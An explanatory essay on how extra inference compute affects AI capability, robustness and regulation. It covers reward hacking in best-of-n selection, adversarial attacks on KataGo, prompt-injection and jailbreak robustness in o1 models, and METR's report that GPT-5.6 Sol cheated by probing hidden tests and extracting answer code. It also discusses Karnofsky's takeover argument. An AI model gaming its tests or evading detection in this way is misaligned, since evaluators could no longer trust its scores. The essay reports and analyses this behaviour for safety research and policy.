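where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the score peaks at 16 answers, it returns to its starting level at about 4,200. If it peaks at 1,000, it returns at about 50 billion. Whether a moderate best-of-n is safe or harmful can therefore depend on how good the reward model is.

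Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and selection will then favour answers that are far too long. Independent normal errors alone would never make the gold score fall. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A language model five times larger gained less from selection, though its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

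The experiment used GPT-3-era models. Its gold scores came from a model, so it leaves out the additional error that people introduce when they mislabel answers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined how much additional data helps, using up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers per question. The highest gold gain across all selection strengths followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The gold scores also departed from a normal distribution, especially at the extremes, so the half-and-half result shouldn't be applied directly to real reward models.

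### Selecting more cautiously

The same rise and fall appears when the true measure is whether an answer is correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n chose from more answers.

Its remedy is to treat high scores for unusual answers as unreliable. The method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the prediction is poor for a new answer, that answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as the number of answers grew.

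A candidate with a lower score can be the better choice if its score is more reliable. Suppose true quality is again standard normal, candidate A has a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and candidate B has a score of 3.5 with an error variance of 4. Plain best-of-n would choose B, but by the formula for normal errors, A's expected quality is 3/1.25 = 2.4, while B's is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

Penalising unfamiliar answers can go too far, because an excellent new answer is also unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises an earlier pessimistic method for rejecting answers that were slightly unfamiliar but better. The penalty also does not help when the reward model is wrong about familiar answers.

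Another remedy is to limit the strength of selection before it does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection on an imperfect reward must eventually reduce true quality. Its method, HedgeTune, looks for the selection strength that maximizes true quality, and it outperformed ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation. A developer still needs some reliable measurements of true quality to find that strength, because the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall.

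### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit the evaluator, which nobody was trying to do in the experiments above. Their target was KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which uses a network and a tree search much as AlphaZero does. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

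The first successful opponent won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another opponent against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent steers the game towards positions where KataGo misjudges the safety of a large group of its own stones. Amateurs easily beat it, so its wins against KataGo don't come from playing Go well.

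| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

A visit is roughly one simulation. KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two win rates could each be off by more than ten percentage points because they rest on only 50 games.

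More search improved KataGo's results against this opponent, but slowly. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million gained it about 460 points by the Elo formula, or about 40 per doubling. AlphaGo Zero gained an average of 150 points per doubling in ordinary play, but its searches were much shorter, and each doubling may be worth more in shorter searches.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the group. Averaging the network's evaluations can't remove a mistake that it repeats from position to position, so the estimate stays high until many simulations reach the capture.

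Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the opponent also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo account online.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions that show the weakness to start 0.08% of its training games. The original opponent soon lost all 50 test games against an updated KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after more training against the updated program, the opponent won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

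In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later version of this repair and two other defences. One alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which applies small filters across the board, with a transformer. The researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program.

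| Defence | Opponent's win rate against 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training from examples of the weakness | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three programs still misjudged variations of the same kind of position. The transformer's errors are the strongest evidence against the suggestion by KataGo's developer that the filters were the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that only plays copies of itself may rarely reach such positions, and training would then do little to correct its evaluation of them.

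The defences did make attacks harder. A separately trained opponent won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so a longer search almost eliminated that particular attack. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but no version they tested was as reliable in these positions as an ordinary human player.

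### When longer reasoning resists attack

OpenAI got more encouraging results with language models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason while attackers tried to make them break instructions. They didn't train the models against the attacks.

In one set of tests, the models had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker could write anything. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but for any fixed effort, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model had enough time to reason.

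Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels each took about 16, so the improvement wasn't steady. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. When the researchers reused prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

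Reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the policy, and longer reasoning did not make the policy clearer. Attacks that made the model reason less also worked well against o1-mini. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

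These results are compatible with KataGo's losses. In the mathematics tests, the model had a clear instruction, and more reasoning gave it more chances to detect that the attacker's text conflicted with that instruction. KataGo's search, by contrast, had to rely repeatedly on the same mistaken evaluation. When a policy is ambiguous, the language model is in a similar position to KataGo's because it has no reliable standard for checking its answer.

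Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. Reasoning can help a model apply what it learned, but it can't be relied on to make up for gaps in its training.

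### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer without an attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built five main tasks to look for conditions under which longer reasoning reduces accuracy, and found some. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Because the researchers designed the tasks to expose failures, the results show that the problem exists but don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The effect hardly appeared on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so longer reasoning seems to cause different mistakes than larger model size does.

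Training can remove at least some of these failures. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained model answered questions about sound, and its accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the results were erratic and longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, longer reasoning helped, and accuracy peaked at 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

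### What GPT-5.6 Sol did to its tests

A capable model can find errors even in an evaluator written by programmers. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model works on software tasks, and a scoring procedure decides whether it has succeeded.

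GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
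|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts removed | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the testers treat the same attempts. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Counting every detected cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Undetected cheating would inflate the figure. The testers judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

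The scoring software accepted answers that its designers would have rejected, much as a reward model can overrate a bad answer. We can't tell from this case how much of the cheating came from extra computation, because METR didn't report how cheating varied with the budget. METR also notes that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats.

A method for detecting cheating is another evaluation that a model could learn to exploit. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported its model's bad behaviour, partly because the company had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. If later models appeared to behave much better, METR would worry that training had taught the models to evade detection.

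### When is more search safe?

A correct check on the final answer prevents a search from succeeding by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one wrong answer has passed is 63%. After 10,000, it is almost certain. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, more attempts waste computation but can't produce a false success.

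Lean comes close to an exact check for mathematics, if someone has stated the theorem correctly. Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs or do harm that the tests don't measure. For advice, policy or research plans, there is often no exact check.

Exact rules prevent evaluation errors only when the search reaches positions where the rules determine the result. KataGo applies the rules of Go perfectly, but it depends on its network to evaluate unfinished positions. A search that follows every relevant line to the end of the game doesn't need a learned evaluation, which is why programs can play small endgames perfectly.

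If running the exact check on every candidate takes too much computation, a learned evaluator can choose a shortlist and the exact check can decide which of those to accept. A badly mistaken evaluator may fill the shortlist with wrong answers, in which case the search should return nothing.

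## What changes for testing and regulation when ability depends on the budget per task?

A developer that has just trained a model has enough chips to run many copies of it at once. A model that needs long reasoning can at first do fewer tasks on those chips than one that answers immediately, because each task takes more computation.

### How many copies can the training chips run?

Training on D tokens takes as much computation as generating 3D tokens. The example model from earlier has D = 10¹³, so its training compute could generate 3 × 10¹³ tokens. A copy that writes ten tokens a second without stopping produces about 316 million tokens a year. The training compute could therefore run about 95,000 copies for a year.

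If training took three months, the chips used for it can run about 380,000 copies of the model at once. If each task needs 100 times as many tokens, the chips complete only a hundredth as many tasks, as if there were 3,800 copies.

Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Running at ten tokens a second around the clock, 380,000 copies of a model would process as many tokens a day as 1.4 million people.

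But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, compared with 30,000 tokens for an hour at the speed of human thought. At GPT-5's rate, the 380,000 copies would do the work of 41,000 to 410,000 people.

The calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as in training. They usually don't, because during generation they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses 5% to 30% of a chip's peak speed. If training used 40%, the number of copies would fall to between an eighth and three quarters of the figure above. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to read documents and instructions. However, a developer that also did a lot of reinforcement learning would have more chips for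 a model of the same size and could run more copies.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's inference chips could together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, more than the example model's entire training run. It put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to seven million workers on tasks that GPT-5 can do, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million workers. Dividing the same computation by a common estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, gives about 100,000 workers.

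### From one trained model to a workforce

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky used a similar calculation to argue that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. The computation used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

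Karnofsky's figure is more than 3,000 times the one for the example model, mainly because his training run is so much larger. Developers train larger models on more text, and the number of training tokens, D, determines the number of copies. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would use about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and the same compute could run 17 million copies for a year at ten tokens a second. Karnofsky's figure is 18 times higher than that because he assumes the model takes little compute to run.

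Sceptics had already objected in 2021 that inference might be the bottleneck. OpenAI charged six cents for GPT-3 to write 750 words. At the same price per parameter, the same text from a model 1,000 times larger would cost $60, about as much as a good human writer would charge. But OpenAI's price was far above the cost of the hardware. For GPT-3 to write 250 words a minute, OpenAI charged $1.20 an hour. Writing at that speed used only about a fiftieth of the capacity of a chip that performed 100 trillion operations a second, and such chips rented for less than a dollar an hour.

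By 2025, the objection no longer held for many short software tasks. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If a harder job of the same length took 100 times as many tokens, the model would cost $100 to $1,000 and the objection would apply again.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the clusters projected for about 2027. For comparison, all of the inference capacity Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI in 2025, 19 trillion tokens a day, would be enough for 2.2 million copies that each write 100 tokens a second, roughly ten times human speed.

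### Why twice the chips may give more than twice the output

A company can spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because every copy of the model benefits from the training. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale. With twice as many chips, a company can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so its output more than doubles. Carl Shulman made an earlier version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023.

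Let T be the training compute and I the total inference compute. Epoch AI assumes that a given model's output is proportional to I, and that a developer who divides T by x can keep the output the same by multiplying I by x^c. Reducing T to 1 in this way means multiplying I by T^c, so output must be proportional to

I × T^c

Doubling both T and I multiplies output by 2^(1 + c). Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At c = 1, output is four times as large. Jones's exchange rate in Hex corresponds to c = 1.18, which gives 4.5 times the output. The rate that Villalobos and Atkinson found for training smaller models on more text corresponds to c = 0.58, which gives three times the output.

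No real tradeoff between training and inference compute extends down to a single FLOP of training. Most cover only a few powers of ten, but Epoch AI shows that the increasing-returns result still holds if the tradeoff works within a fixed range of ratios between the two. Even then, the increasing returns end once more training no longer improves performance on the task.

The assumption that output is proportional to I may be harder to satisfy. Twice as many copies produce twice as much only if there is twice as much work they can do separately. More copies also make more mistakes, and Epoch AI leaves out the fall in prices that so much extra output would cause.

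### Two places to use more inference

Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) examines what longer reasoning means for governments. Eight months later he revised it as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He distinguishes inference at deployment, when a model works for its users, from inference during training, when a developer uses a model's long reasoning to make data for the next model. Inference during training, like AlphaGo Zero's self-play, is a one-off cost, while inference at deployment adds to the cost of every task.

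If ability comes mostly from inference at deployment, each new model will have a smaller immediate effect, because the same chips can handle fewer tasks. Ord suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more than hiring people to do the same work. Researchers could then study those systems and show them to political leaders before the systems transform the economy.

That period might be short. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a system that costs ten times a human wage would match that wage in 12 to 17 months.

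A developer can also concentrate its chips on a few tasks. Instead of running 380,000 ordinary copies, it could give 38 tasks 10,000 times the usual computation each. If results keep improving up to that amount of computation, the developer may get a few superhuman results before it has enough chips to do human-level work in large quantities. A small number of copies is therefore reassuring about rapid automation, but much less so about a dangerous task that someone needs to complete only once.

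The budget per task also affects how much a stolen model is worth. A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. In his first essay, Ord concluded that heavy inference at deployment would make weights less valuable to steal. The GovAI report adds an exception for someone who needs only a few answers, such as information for making a chemical or biological weapon. For the example model, a thousand reasoning runs of a million tokens each take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one thirty-thousandth of the computation used in training. Such a thief would still save almost the whole cost of developing the model.

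Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would become less useful to ordinary users if good results required a lot of inference. Large-scale misuse would become more expensive too, but a few dangerous tasks could remain affordable. Because a company can spread inference across many smaller data centres, governments that watch only the largest ones would miss more of that inference.

A developer could also use inference during training, repeatedly improving a model through long reasoning and distillation, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. If it kept the improved models to itself, the public and governments might not know how capable the best systems were. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose their systems' current abilities and their plans for improving them. He adds that, as of October 2025, no laboratory was known to have made this repeated improvement work for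 language models.

The essay claims that inference at deployment would "derail" regulation based on training compute, while the GovAI report claims more cautiously that it could "potentially undermine" such regulation. Ord wrote both, so their agreement isn't independent support for his argument.

### What counts towards the EU threshold?

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". A model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the provider can contest that presumption.

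In an annex to its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) explains which computation providers have to count.

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a larger model from which the provider distils this one | No |
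| Training separate reward models or value functions | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) | No |
| Research that helps only through what the staff learn from it | No |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The Act doesn't cover a program that only plays Go, but under the same rules AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would total about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, including self-play. If DeepMind had published the games before training on them, only the learning would have to count, at about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

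The exemption for larger models used in distillation could also matter. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with 10¹² parameters, generate 10¹² tokens of text with it, and then train a model with 10¹¹ parameters on that text. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²³. The smaller model's count is therefore 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, although its abilities come from a model trained with ten times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model because of its capabilities.

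### Why the threshold leaves out test-time compute

Under the Act, the count covers computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment". A provider can estimate that amount before release but can't know how much computation every later user will spend on a task. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord adds that the threshold is meant to identify dangerous objects. If it included test-time compute, the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, depending on how they use it.

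His essay's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute, which the threshold does not count, is worth about a fivefold increase (0.7 powers of ten) in pre-training compute. The example model, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the EU threshold, but with ten times as much reasoning per task it might perform like a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold. This effect could be far larger than the 30% error the European Commission allows in providers' estimates of training compute.

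In a more extreme example from Ord, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference. The GovAI report repeats the example but says that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. At those rates, 10,000 times the inference could match anywhere from 81 to 10,000 times the training. The gains also often level off after a few powers of ten. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, as evidence that this limit is moving. But because o3 and o1-mini are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much one model would gain from 10,000 times the computation.

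The report also makes a case for keeping thresholds based on training compute. Models trained with large amounts of compute benefit from longer reasoning too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold.

The EU threshold may also be too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure, but it hadn't committed to doing so. A higher threshold would exempt more models that are no longer exceptional, but also more that become dangerous only with a large budget per task.

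The threshold is also limited if companies keep their best models to themselves. According to Ord, the Act requires oversight only once a provider places a model on the EU market, though the European Commission could learn of some models before their release. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected providers to notify it within two weeks if they were already training or planning such a model for the market. Because this applied only to models meant for the market, a company might not have to report one that it intended only for its own research.

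### What else could a law measure?

One option in the GovAI report is to add a second, lower threshold. A law could cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, as well as models above 10²⁴ FLOP that the developer has trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover the example model, but regulators would have to decide what counts as training for long reasoning.

Another option is to regulate models by what they can do when testers give them plenty of computation. Ord thinks the EU could do this under the existing AI Act, because the Commission can designate models by their capabilities. He also notes that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, requires them to take inference compute into account.

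California's SB 53 combines a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a test of the company's revenue. Ord doesn't think the law allows a switch to capability thresholds. Revenue may still be useful evidence, since a company with a large income can afford both a lot of inference and the staff to comply with the rules. But it gives regulators little information about users, and a customer with a large budget could get much more out of a small company's model than the company does.

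Keep the Future Human, a proposal to halt the development of the most powerful AI, would directly cap computation at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for inference. The inference cap is very high, close to the combined speed of all the chips that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI used for inference in 2025. It also limits speed but not the total computation for a task, so a system could run at the cap for one day and use more computation than it took to train the example model.

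### A safety test covers only the budget tested

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but a model that fails a task in testing may succeed with more computation. Suppose testers give a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 100 about 37% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts with that model, and could recognise a success, would almost certainly find one.

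Testers can't solve this just by making more attempts. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the model's chance of success on each attempt would have to be below about 0.005%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 attempts without a success. If each attempt takes hours and costs $100, the test would cost about $5.8 million.

Testers can measure how performance changes with the budget and estimate performance at budgets larger than those they tested. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argued that single scores hide trends that matter for safety, and proposed evaluating models with curves of performance against compute. He also wants preparedness frameworks, the policies companies use to decide what safeguards a model needs, to account for realistic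 uses of large amounts of computation.

An invented example shows what a single score can hide.

| Budget per task | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 45% | 40% |
| $100 | 47% | 60% |

A would appear more capable in a test with $1 per task, and B would in a test with $100. If a company required stronger safeguards at a success rate of 50%, B would reach that threshold only in the most expensive test. Even that test doesn't show B's limit, because its success rate is still rising by 20 points for every tenfold increase in the budget. A's rate is levelling off, although a better search method might raise it further.

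A test's limit should at least allow the model to finish. GPT-5 used so many tokens on METR's one-hour tasks that a limit of 50,000 would have made it fail many that it could do. The $300 limit in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark was too low for three problems that Astra later solved. A test for ordinary use can set a similar limit on purpose, but a test for misuse needs to consider what a determined attacker would pay. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference, so the version most people used wasn't the strongest available.

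Larger budgets make testing expensive. Ten attempts at each of 500 tasks cost $5,000 at $1 an attempt and $500,000 at $100. Testers can save money by running every task with a small budget and only a sample with a large one. They can also record partial progress, such as how many steps of a simulated attack the model completed. A model that gets further with each increase in budget deserves more concern than one that always fails at the first step.

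Computation used for evaluations doesn't count towards the compute threshold in EU law, so the threshold doesn't discourage such tests. The European Commission acknowledged that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might use inconsistent ones at first. It said the AI Office, which enforces the rules, would work out a common approach if necessary. That approach would need to specify budgets, because otherwise two laboratories could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

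Test results also go out of date. If a test covers up to 100 times the usual budget and the price of computation halves every two years, the usual budget will cover the whole tested range after about 13 years. Better software for running the model could shorten that a great deal. New versions of a model arrive much sooner. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a test of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

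### One model, two scores

The software around a model can matter as much as its budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which people can solve every environment. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which treats models from every developer alike. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text and other information available to it at each step).

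The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, because all of them can run under the same conditions. For a safety test, the higher score may be more important, since people who want to misuse a model will look for the set-up that works best. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the difference comes from computation. Managing the context differently can change how many tokens a model uses, so to compare the software fairly, testers would also have to give both versions the same budget.
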